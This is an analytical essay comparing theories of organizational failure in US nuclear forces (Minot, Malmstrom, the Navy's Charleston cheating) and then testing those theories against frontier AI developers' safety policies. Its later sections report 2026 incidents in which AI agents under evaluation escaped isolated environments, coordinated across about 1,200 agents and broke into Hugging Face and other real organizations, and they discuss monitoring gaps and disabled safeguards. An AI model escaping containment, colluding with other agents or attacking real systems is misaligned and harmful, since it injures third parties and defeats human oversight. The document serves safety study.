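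Bad senior leadership could explain the gap between the Air Force and the Navy, but not the gap between bombers and missiles, which had the same secretary and chief of staff. The complacency explanation predicts decline in all three forces, because each had gone decades without a disaster. The budget explanation predicts the most decay where the cuts were deepest. The task force gives no figures for each force, but people told Spencer and colleagues that the Navy kept high standards on less generous budgets. Their impression is weak evidence against budget cuts as the main cause.

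Neither normalization of deviance nor bad junior leadership clearly predicts which force would decline. Safety culture theory would explain the difference by better cultures in the missile and submarine forces, but it's hard to see how anyone could have used it to single out the bomber force in advance.

The second comparison is between the periods before and after 2008. If bad leaders, low priority or complacency had been the whole problem, the missile force should have improved once the Air Force had new leaders, a new command and a recent scare. These explanations fit the record on weapons handling well, since the Defense Science Board judged in 2011 that the risk of another unauthorized transfer was near zero, but they fit the record of the missile crews poorly.

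People who blame lost priority can reply that the nuclear mission never really regained it. In the Department of Defense review of June 2014, Hagel's outside reviewers described a "say-do gap" in which leaders called the mission uniquely important while crews went without parts, facilities and qualified people. Fujii-Takamoto adds that a three-star general led Global Strike Command, which had to compete with commands led by four-star generals.

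These shortages are also evidence for the budget explanation. But they don't explain the cheating, whose most obvious cause was commanders' intense interest in test scores. Safety culture theory explains it better, because Reason would expect people to hide what they don't know when they are punished for honest errors. Snook's model of drift also partly fits, since it includes a stage in which managers react to a failure by tightening the rules too much.

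The third comparison is with the Navy, which announced its own cheating case in February 2014, weeks after the news from Malmstrom. Senior enlisted sailors at a training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, had shared the answers to an exam that qualified them to instruct others on nuclear reactors. The unit trains people to run the reactors of submarines and aircraft carriers and has no role in nuclear weapons. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors. Admiral John Richardson, who ran the reactor program, told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years.

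The cheating at Charleston is hard to explain with most of the rival explanations. The Navy can't move a submarine without its reactor, so reactor work never lost its priority. The program also had a tradition of expert leadership going back to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it for more than 30 years and personally chose its officers. If Richardson's dates are right, the cheating was already under way in 2008, when Admiral Donald, then head of the same program, found that the Air Force lacked a culture of looking for its own weaknesses.

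Merton's strain theory fits Charleston better, since the sailors had to pass the exam to get a job they wanted. Because they were cheating to qualify, a demand for perfect scores can't be necessary for this kind of cheating, which slightly weakens the case against Malmstrom's zero-defect regime. The Navy did better than Malmstrom on Reason's measure of reporting, because it learned of the cheating from a sailor who was offered the answers and turned his colleagues in.

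The fourth comparison is of a single rule, the use of signed custody forms, which the Air Force dropped for bomber weapons but kept for ICBM warheads. A form costs almost nothing, so a smaller budget shouldn't have affected one more than the other. The same senior leaders were responsible for both kinds of weapon, and both had clean records.

Drift explains the difference best, because the form could easily come to seem like needless paperwork for weapons that normally stayed on the base. Lost priority explains it only in part, because the ICBMs also belonged to a command whose main mission was not nuclear weapons but space.

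The table rates how well each explanation predicts the four results. Merton's theory shares a row with safety culture because both concern how people respond to demands and punishment.

| Explanation | Bombers worse than missiles and submarines in 2007 | Malmstrom after the reforms | Cheating at Charleston | Forms kept only for ICBM warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cuts | Unclear, without figures for each force | Partly, since shortages continued | Poor | Poor |
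| Senior leaders | Partly, for the Navy only | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Junior leaders | No clear prediction | Partly, since squadron leaders missed or tolerated it | Partly, since senior enlisted sailors cheated | Poor |
| Lost priority | Good | Poor, unless priority never returned | Poor | Partly |
| Normalization of deviance | No clear prediction | Partly, for tolerated help on tests | Poor, since sailors hid it | Partly |
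| Drift | Good | Partly, through overcorrection | No clear prediction | Good |
| Complacency | Poor | Poor | No clear prediction | Poor |
| Safety culture and strain | Only in hindsight | Good | Mostly good | No clear prediction |

No explanation does well on all four comparisons. Lost priority and drift do best on the bomber force in 2007, and safety culture and strain do best on the two cheating cases. This supports the view that the Air Force had two different failures. The ratings shouldn't carry too much weight, because there are only four comparisons and it's easy to reword a prediction once the result is known.

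### Two studies that weigh the causes

Spencer and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people with a part in the nuclear mission since 1986 and held two workshops. They arrived at five "root causes" of the Minot and Taiwan incidents:

1. Changes in national policy and oversight, including less interest from Congress
2. Reorganization, and the growth of conventional missions
3. The Air Force's loss of focus on nuclear work
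4. Failure of leadership
5. Failure to maintain expertise

They call leadership failure their most prominent finding, but they distinguish leadership, or inspiring people toward a goal, from management, which covers planning, staffing and supervision. They think much of what earlier inquiries called bad leadership was bad management. The scheduling at Minot is a good example, since inspiring the staff would not have corrected the whiteboard.

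Spencer and colleagues concede that a true root cause analysis is impossible because nobody can go back, change one decision and see what happens. They also doubt that removing one or two of the external factors would have prevented either incident. If they are right, it isn't clear what it means to call one cause more prominent than another. A cause's prominence may mostly reflect how often their interviewees mentioned it.

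Those people also had a stake in the answer. The Air Force's nuclear staff paid for the study, and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, which built the B-2 bomber, organized one of the workshops for six retired generals and admirals. Former commanders of nuclear forces are well placed to notice neglect, but they are also unlikely to conclude that the nuclear mission had received too much attention.

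The study's comparison with the Navy is its most useful part. General Curtis LeMay, who built up Strategic Air Command, and Rickover were similar men who demanded similar standards, but Rickover's standards lasted. Spencer and colleagues suggest that this was because the Navy needs nuclear skills to propel its ships, whatever happens to its nuclear weapons, while the Air Force can fly without those skills. The cheating at Charleston shows that this need did not fully protect the Navy's standards.

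Fujii-Takamoto compares the investigators' analysis of the Malmstrom cheating, which used Reason's model, with one by the management scholars Lee Bolman and Terrence Deal. Bolman and Deal look at an organization through four "frames": its structure, its management of people, its internal politics over scarce resources, and its culture.

His best argument comes from treating the scandals as a problem of managing people. A bomber crew can count bombs on target and a transport crew can count supplies delivered, but when an ICBM crew does its job perfectly, nothing happens. Commanders still had to rank their officers for promotion, and a test average of 99 was easier to defend than a general impression. On this account, commanders valued test scores partly because there was little else to measure in deterrence work, which would have been true even with a larger budget or better generals.

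Under his structural frame, he adds that the missile force moved its instructors and evaluators out of the operational squadrons. Junior officers could outnumber senior officers in a squadron by as much as 17 to 1, so the young crews had few experienced people to learn from. Crews also complained that senior leaders took their own tests together, which looked to them like leaders helping each other.

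Fujii-Takamoto thinks the investigators overlooked long neglect, but that neglect affected all three missile bases, and the investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom. In their survey, officers at Malmstrom had significantly less confidence in the fairness and integrity of their tests than officers at the other two bases. He cautions that the survey took place after the scandal became public, which may have made people at Malmstrom more willing to admit problems. If the difference was real, long neglect doesn't explain what made the shared problems worse at Malmstrom.

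His test of the model is also too easy. He set out to prove the model valid, and almost anything fits into one of its frames, which cover structure, people, politics and culture. The model is useful for noticing causes that investigators have missed, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of them mattered.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations account for different parts of what happened at Minot. Lost priority, together with the budget cuts it encouraged, explains why nuclear units came under pressure. Drift, and to a lesser extent normalization and complacency, explain how crews under that pressure came to give up their safeguards. Schlesinger's task force combines both kinds of explanation without using the theorists' terms. It describes a gradual decline through many independent changes that "seemed unremarkable at the time", which is almost exactly what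 Dekker means by drift.

The task force's inspection figures help explain why nobody stopped it. From 1988 to 1991, the last full years of Strategic Air Command, Air Force units passed 126 of 149 surety inspections, or 85 percent. From 1992 to 2007 they passed 225 of 275, or 82 percent. In 2006 and 2007 they passed all 18.

If the units were getting much worse, the inspectors' standards must have fallen at about the same rate, as Dekker would expect. A smaller budget or a lower priority might just as easily have led to more failed inspections. They probably contributed by reducing the nuclear experience of inspection staff, which fell from an average of 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007. The inspection results cover every type of nuclear unit in the Air Force, so good results elsewhere could be hiding some of the decline in the bomber force.

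Failed leadership is partly a question of who was responsible for the decline, which is separate from what caused it. Gates didn't have to decide between drift and lost priority before dismissing Wynne and Moseley. A leader can be responsible for a decline he didn't start if it was his job to notice it. But replacing him won't stop the decline if its causes remain.

The explanations do compete over the cheating at Malmstrom, where they imply different remedies. If missileers cheated because the country had neglected them, they needed money, better facilities and respect, but if they cheated because an honest score of 93 percent could damage their careers, the Air Force needed to change how it used the tests. It did both in 2014, which was sensible but makes it very hard to tell which worked. Instructors in the Navy's reactor program at Charleston also cheated, even though the program had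 a vital job, which favors the second explanation.

The lost-priority explanation also predicts that attention will fade again after each round of reform, and the evidence for this is mixed so far. The June 2014 Department of Defense review found that after the 2008 reforms "the level of attention soon waned" in many areas. Crews told the reviewers that a sometimes draconian response to bad publicity would give way to business as usual within months. Attention to inspections had lasted much better than attention to staffing and spare parts. The Air Force had already given missile officers their own career field before that review, and it has since raised Global Strike Command to a four-star command (Chapman 2017, *Missileer*). In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon was still working through the 2014 recommendations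 but should monitor its progress better. In 2024 the Pentagon decided to keep its replacement for the Minuteman III, although the estimated cost had risen to about $141 billion. Funding has clearly continued this time, but a new missile is weak evidence about whether anyone is monitoring how crews do their work. Chapman, a missile officer who was about to take command of a squadron, warned against assuming that the reforms would prevent the old neglect from returning.

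## What the theories predict about AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI are a stricter test of these theories than the nuclear scandals, because anyone can write down what the theories imply about these companies and then compare it with the record.

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a more capable model every few months. Before a release, they run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. They run risky tests in sandboxes, computing environments that should have no route to outside systems. Many have also published a frontier safety policy, which sets rules for which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

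### Six predictions

| Prediction | Source | Sign to look for | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety thresholds loosen after uneventful releases or rivals' moves | Vaughan for releases, Rasmussen for rivals | Revisions that weaken a threshold and cite past releases or competitors | Thresholds hold or tighten through a long quiet period with strong competition |
| 2. Teams adopt shortcuts in testing and containment that reviewers don't see | Snook, Rasmussen | Logs that differ from the written procedure, and reviews that describe only the procedure | Surprise audits find that practice matches the procedure, or that reviewers knew of the differences |
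| 3. Layered safeguards share an assumption and fail together | Common-cause failure, Sagan | Several safeguards miss the same problem more often than their separate error rates imply | Joint failures are about as rare as independent errors would make them |
| 4. Evaluations narrow while models keep passing | Dekker | Less testing for each gain in capability, with steady pass rates | Testing keeps up with capability, or models fail more often and releases wait |
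| 5. After an incident, rules multiply and compliance for show grows | Snook, Reason | More forms and sign-offs, but no better results on surprise tests | Few new rules, or new rules and better results on surprise tests |
| 6. Warnings are on file before the event | Turner | A dated document that describes the failure and reached people who could have acted | An investigation with full access finds no such document |

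The prediction about thresholds combines two different processes. The engineers Vaughan studied relaxed their standard because shuttles kept coming back, and they believed the relaxed standard was safe. A company that relaxes a threshold because a rival has released a similar model may still think the old threshold was right, but too expensive to keep alone. Rasmussen's theory covers that case, but normalization of deviance doesn't, because it requires people to believe in good faith that the relaxed standard is safe.

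Even people who know the danger seem likely to take hidden shortcuts. A commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay about whether AI companies could stop a dangerous project, describes a laboratory for dangerous viruses where the commenter's wife worked. The staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, but they still put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits and worked through the night to finish experiments. The story is secondhand, but ignorance seems unlikely to explain the shortcuts it describes.

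Shared failures are the easiest of the six to measure before anything goes wrong. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests, and a second model that checks the answers also misses 5 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of harmful requests will get past both. If testers find that 2 percent do, the safeguards are failing together eight times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

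The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their scope. The Air Force's surety inspections increased before 2007 and still missed the shortcuts at Minot. A high pass rate isn't reassuring either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that general gains in capability often improve a model's scores on safety measures without reducing the overall risk. But a model passes a test of dangerous capabilities when it can't do something harmful, so more capable models should fail more often. A long run of passes would then be suspicious, as the Air Force's perfect inspection record in 2006 and 2007 should have been.

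The case for expecting AI developers to comply only for show comes partly from attempts to learn from safer industries. *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies* collects notes on how aircraft carriers, power plants and hospitals avoid accidents. One commenter doubts that most of these practices would suit AI research, and predicts that companies copying them anyway will get "symbolic ineffectual actions plus normalization of deviance". *Carefully bootstrapped alignment* relays a similar account from people in biosafety, who said that staff see rules such as a 15-minute hand wash as protecting the institution and learn to tune them out.

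People warn about AI constantly, so the prediction about warnings has to be read strictly. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" within a year for coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on a user's computer, because users, himself included, give these agents almost complete control and relax each time nothing goes wrong. He also admitted that he had been predicting a major attack every six months and that it hadn't happened. With enough forecasters like him, somebody will have predicted nearly any incident. A warning is evidence for Turner's theory only if it described the weakness that led to the incident and if people inside the company had it but didn't connect it with what else they knew. It isn't evidence for the theory if leaders understood the warning and made an ordinary decision to take the risk.

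### Vaughan's theory applied to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are already in the kind of period that preceded earlier disasters. It names four mechanisms. Production pressure, false assurance from prior success, and structural secrecy are close to Vaughan's causes. Under production pressure, the paper argues, people who want to wait end up having to prove that going ahead is dangerous. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators come to trust and rely on the companies they regulate.

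Barkett and colleagues use the Challenger and Three Mile Island accidents to illustrate the mechanisms their account shares with Vaughan's. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down in 1979 after a valve stuck open. Operators there had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them.

The example given for the loss of oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was nominally overseeing, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

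Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms in AI development. Companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China. Companies treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and companies write, run and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. This part of the argument is persuasive because that is mostly what the shuttle engineers did.

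The evidence for two of the mechanisms is weaker. Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four, but they describe AI governance as "embryonic", and oversight that barely exists can't have eroded much. Their evidence for structural secrecy includes the public resignations of safety researchers who said their companies put products first. But researchers who resign over a company's priorities have often already told their managers about their concerns. If the managers heard those concerns and went ahead, the resignations fit Perrow's explanation that managers have the power to overrule at least as well.

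The three disasters also show only that these mechanisms can precede an accident. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and concede that the cases don't show how often the mechanisms end in failure.

The resignations at AI developers, the revisions of safety policies and the gap between test results and behavior in use would all fit normalization of deviance. That would not prove it, because they would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Where both explanations predict the same evidence, it gives no reason to prefer either.

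Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers know much more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. The nuclear record gives them some support, because expertise ran out even though the staff officers interviewed for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2001 were well aware that this was happening.

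### Normalization or learning?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test in which researchers compare the changes between successive versions of each company's safety policy with outside events. If the company is learning, revisions should follow new safety findings. If it is normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched.

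Timing alone will settle little, because competitive events are so common. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals' major releases come at random, on average once every three weeks. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e^(−30/21) ≈ 0.76.

Even if a company paid no attention to its rivals, about three-quarters of its revisions would therefore follow a rival's release, and there would be about a 25 percent chance that all of its first five did.

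A bigger problem is that the test would probably have classed NASA's decisions before the Challenger accident as learning. NASA's engineers came to accept eroded seals because of new calculations and tests, not in response to a competitor's launch. The test can identify a company that gives up safeguards to keep up with its rivals, but it can miss the good-faith process that Vaughan described.

Learning could also be mistaken for normalization, because a company that learns a threshold is too strict has good reason to relax it. If it does so soon after a rival's release, the timing will look bad whatever the reason.

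It is more useful to ask where the new limit came from. By late 1985, NASA was judging erosion by whether it was "within experience", a limit that grew to include whatever had already happened. If an AI company repeatedly moves its threshold to just above what its newest model can do, and has no separate argument that the new level is safe, it is probably normalizing deviance. If it can justify the new threshold without referring to that model, it is more likely to be learning. Competitive pressure is a third possibility, and the most likely one if the company's estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Stated reasons can be misleading, so researchers would need internal documents, like those Vaughan had from NASA, as well as the published versions.

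### Were Barkett and colleagues the first?

Barkett and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first sustained application of this literature to frontier AI development. The claim holds only if "sustained" and "frontier" are read strictly.

People have been applying related theories to AI for years. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, argues that any organization using AI where errors could be catastrophic must work as a high-reliability organization. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) draws on high-reliability theory and Perrow's work. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses risk assessment and the study of near misses from oil refining.

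By 2025, writers had also applied Vaughan's theory to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, is about companies that let a language model's output trigger consequential actions without checking it. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads (prompt injection). Rehberger describes a series of "temporary" shortcuts that become the new baseline because nothing goes wrong. Willison (2025) recommended the essay in a post with the same title and wondered whether anyone would care before such an attack did real economic harm.

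Rehberger's mechanism is close to Vaughan's, but it isn't clear that the companies he describes had a standard to depart from. Security engineers hold that software should never trust a model's output. Many of the companies may never have adopted that rule, in which case they were careless from the start.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is an academic paper that drew on Vaughan's work two months before Barkett and colleagues did. It covers AI systems of every kind, including medical and hiring software, and treats normalization of deviance as one of several hazards, along with constant rush, suppressed bad news and risk management performed for its own sake. It also stresses that an accident can happen when every component works as designed.

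That point supports Perrow's theory of normal accidents, a rival to Vaughan's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (August 2026) applied Perrow's term to an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, another AI company. A normal accident can happen without anyone having loosened a standard beforehand, so an incident at an AI company is evidence of normalization only if investigators also find that standards were loosened in earlier steps.

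### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The nuclear forces had detailed written standards, many of them decades old. AI developers began publishing safety policies only in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes some of the field's problems to a lack of scientific consensus and others to a poor fit with established ways of managing risk.

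A developer can't deviate from a standard that doesn't exist. Barkett and colleagues argue that practices that would count as deviant in a mature field become the standard in a young one. That may be more dangerous than normalization of deviance, but it is a different process, and it leaves no earlier rule to compare later practice with. The prediction about thresholds can therefore be tested only from 2023 onward, and only where a company wrote down something definite.

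AI developers also have a different task from the weapon crews at Minot, who had to look through a window and read a label, and for whom the right answer never changed. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is by an AI safety researcher whose former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. He writes that they knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions, and could compare every test with a detailed model of how the part worked. Nobody can write such a specification for a future AI that founds and runs companies, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

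One commenter replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. The author answered that a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. He seems right about the advanced systems he has in mind, but the commenter's approach could still help with current ones.

Constant change also weakens the evidence from a clean record. The 17 or so ferry flights from Minot at least resembled each other, but each new model is partly a different system, so its predecessors' record is only limited evidence about it. A widely used model may, however, handle millions of requests a day, which is excellent evidence about common harms. So developers have plenty of reassuring evidence about ordinary use and very little about rare disasters, and they could easily mistake one for the other.

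AI developers and the bomber force are almost opposites in prestige and resources. Nuclear work in the bomber force had lost standing, and crews had little practice at it. AI developers attract money and ambitious people, and their staff work with the real systems every day. Explanations that depend on neglect or lack of practice therefore don't apply to AI developers. Explanations based on production pressure apply very well. No rival gained if missiles left Minot a week late, but a company that releases a model late may lose customers.

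These differences affect some predictions more than others. Hidden shortcuts require only busy people, and shared failures require only safeguards with something in common, so both should occur as readily in AI companies as in the Air Force. Strong competition should, if anything, make companies more likely to loosen thresholds. Evaluations probably won't shrink as the bombers' readiness inspections did, because young companies are still inventing them, but the evaluations may well fall behind what the models can do.

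The prediction about multiplying rules looks weakest. Minot could tolerate near-constant inspection because no competitor was overtaking it. An AI company inspected that often would lose a lot of ground to competitors, so after an incident it is more likely to add documents than procedures that delay its work. Compliance for show could still grow, but without the exhausting inspections that accompanied it in the Air Force.

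### Challenger or Minot?

Challenger is the closer model for decisions about releases. NASA was also flying an experimental machine under schedule pressure, and its engineers worked out how much damage was acceptable only after seeing some. Barkett and colleagues contrast AI companies with NASA, which they say drifted within mature procedures. The launch reviews were mature, but the 0.090-inch limit for the seals was about as new as any AI threshold. NASA's engineers also accepted the damage openly, in charts and signed waivers, much as AI companies accept risks in published policies and model reports.

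However, a seal is much easier to inspect than a model. AI researchers often can't tell whether odd behavior is a warning or just how the model works, so normalization may be harder to prove in AI even where it is happening.

For containment, Minot is the better comparison. The rule that a dangerous system must stay isolated during testing is clear and older than these companies. Checking whether a sandbox has a route out is much simpler than judging whether a model is safe to release. A team that is sure the sandbox is sealed, or that the model is too weak to escape, has the same reason to skip the check as crews who were sure they were handling dummy warheads.

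But unlike a warhead, a model can look for a way out. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, in which agents under evaluation escaped by combining several weaknesses. In the earlier illustration, the chance that all four checks failed was 1 in 100 million. If an agent could make a million attempts at those odds, it would have about a 1 percent chance of getting through at least once, even though the checks were independent.

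## What the record of AI developers shows so far

As of December 2026, the public record supports three of the six predictions about AI developers and contradicts one. The other two can't be tested yet. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, so the table separates it from what outsiders have found.

| Prediction | Verdict | Companies' own accounts | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looser thresholds | Supported for rivals' moves, not for uneventful releases | Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause | An analysis of the wording of OpenAI's framework |
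| 2. Hidden shortcuts | Not yet testable | Gaps in monitoring, but no published procedure to compare them with | Untested allegations in a lawsuit |
| 3. Shared failures | Supported | OpenAI and Anthropic on why nobody stopped the escapes | A study of the agents' conduct, but not of OpenAI's safeguards |
| 4. Narrower tests, steady passes | Contradicted | More worrying test results at Anthropic | A press report of a delayed release |
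| 5. More rules, compliance for show | Not yet testable | Many new rules at OpenAI | No surprise tests |
| 6. Warnings on file | Supported | Dated warnings in OpenAI's report | None from anyone with full access |

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which called for stricter safeguards as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026.

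Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the revisions. The last column of this table is a judgment and doesn't come from the company.

| Version | Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | Tighter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No requirement to secure models against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
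| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pledge to pause, but public safety goals and regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a reminder that Anthropic may still pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust that oversees Anthropic to request outside review of risk reports | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

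Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy as version 3.0. The policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests couldn't show conclusively whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

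Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition harder to notice.

Rasmussen's theory fits version 3.0 well, because Anthropic still thought the danger was real but gave up a safeguard it considered too burdensome to keep unless other developers did the same. Vaughan's theory fits poorly, because the company didn't argue that the old safeguards were unnecessary or that uneventful releases had proved them too strict.

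The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The essay's writer had been pushing for the change for about a year, so a rival's release in the weeks before the change would be weak evidence of its cause.

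In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

A smaller revision comes closer to what Vaughan described. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the delay had improved the tests at minimal risk, and it changed the interval to six months. As in Vaughan's account, a departure from the rule did no visible harm, and the company then changed the rule openly and in good faith. But the delay was short, and the company had a sensible argument, because rushing makes tests worse.

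The second revision came in May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. That same month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The company called the revision minor. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic narrowed the standard to what it could meet.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risk has changed and announces the adjustment. Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow something. They found that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk. It also allows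 the chief executive alone to deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers have done so.

This method can show what OpenAI is free to do but can't predict its actions. In 2026 the company stopped training twice, which is more than Coggins and colleagues would have expected the framework to guarantee. Anthropic has also applied stricter safeguards as a precaution when it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold. However, both companies' policies let them do less if their rivals do less, which supports Rasmussen's half of the prediction. The other half, that companies relax thresholds because nothing has gone wrong, has no good evidence yet.

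### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe what OpenAI staff had noticed.

| Date | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who handle the July response don't know of the channel |
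| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advise that the evaluation needn't stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service | Staff fix the weaknesses they know of, and evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face discloses an attack, which took place from July 11 to 13 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
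| July 19 and 20 | Another alert leads investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stops the evaluation and tells Hugging Face |

The main outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

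The investigators' findings reveal little about OpenAI as an organization. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information, although the investigators say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that some of their drafting choices reflected a worry that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future.

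OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, another company's test environment and broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest was in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It went unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic had found all three cases by July 24, the day after it began its review. The review eventually covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

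Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Shortcuts or missing rules?

Neither company has published enough for outsiders to compare what its teams did with what its rules required.

OpenAI had a system to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. It began requiring monitoring on such evaluations only afterward, which suggests that leaving them unmonitored was not a shortcut around an existing rule.

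California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has tested this claim. The attorney general also says OpenAI has handed over little beyond public information and redacted messages to outsiders, so it isn't clear how much the state knows about those policies.

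Anthropic's cases look more like practical drift in Snook's sense, because two organizations depended on each other. Anthropic relied on a partner's environment to run its models, much as the bomber crew from Barksdale relied on Minot to have checked the missiles. The company says it is now approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone," which may mean it had been unclear who was supposed to check for an internet connection. If this was unclear from the start, though, the problem did not come from drift.

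### One assumption behind several safeguards

OpenAI provides its models to customers with instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests, and a second model that can review risky actions. It left these protections out of the cybersecurity evaluations, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. This was safe only if the isolated environment contained the models, and the company says it had tested and validated that environment.

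After the attack, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied what the agents did.

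These safeguards didn't fail together, because most of them were switched off. Trust in the isolation made switching them off seem acceptable. The effect was the same as at Minot, where crews skipped their checks because they were sure the load was harmless.

Anthropic's cases are an even closer match. Mexico Business News reports that the models, too, mistook their surroundings for a simulation. A model's reluctance to attack real companies should be a safeguard separate from the containment of the test environment, but in these cases both the reluctance and the tests depended on the mistaken belief that the surroundings were simulated.

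The agents' attempts also weren't independent. Wijk and colleagues found that agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. This means 1,200 agents that share whatever they learn may get past a barrier that would stop each of them working alone.

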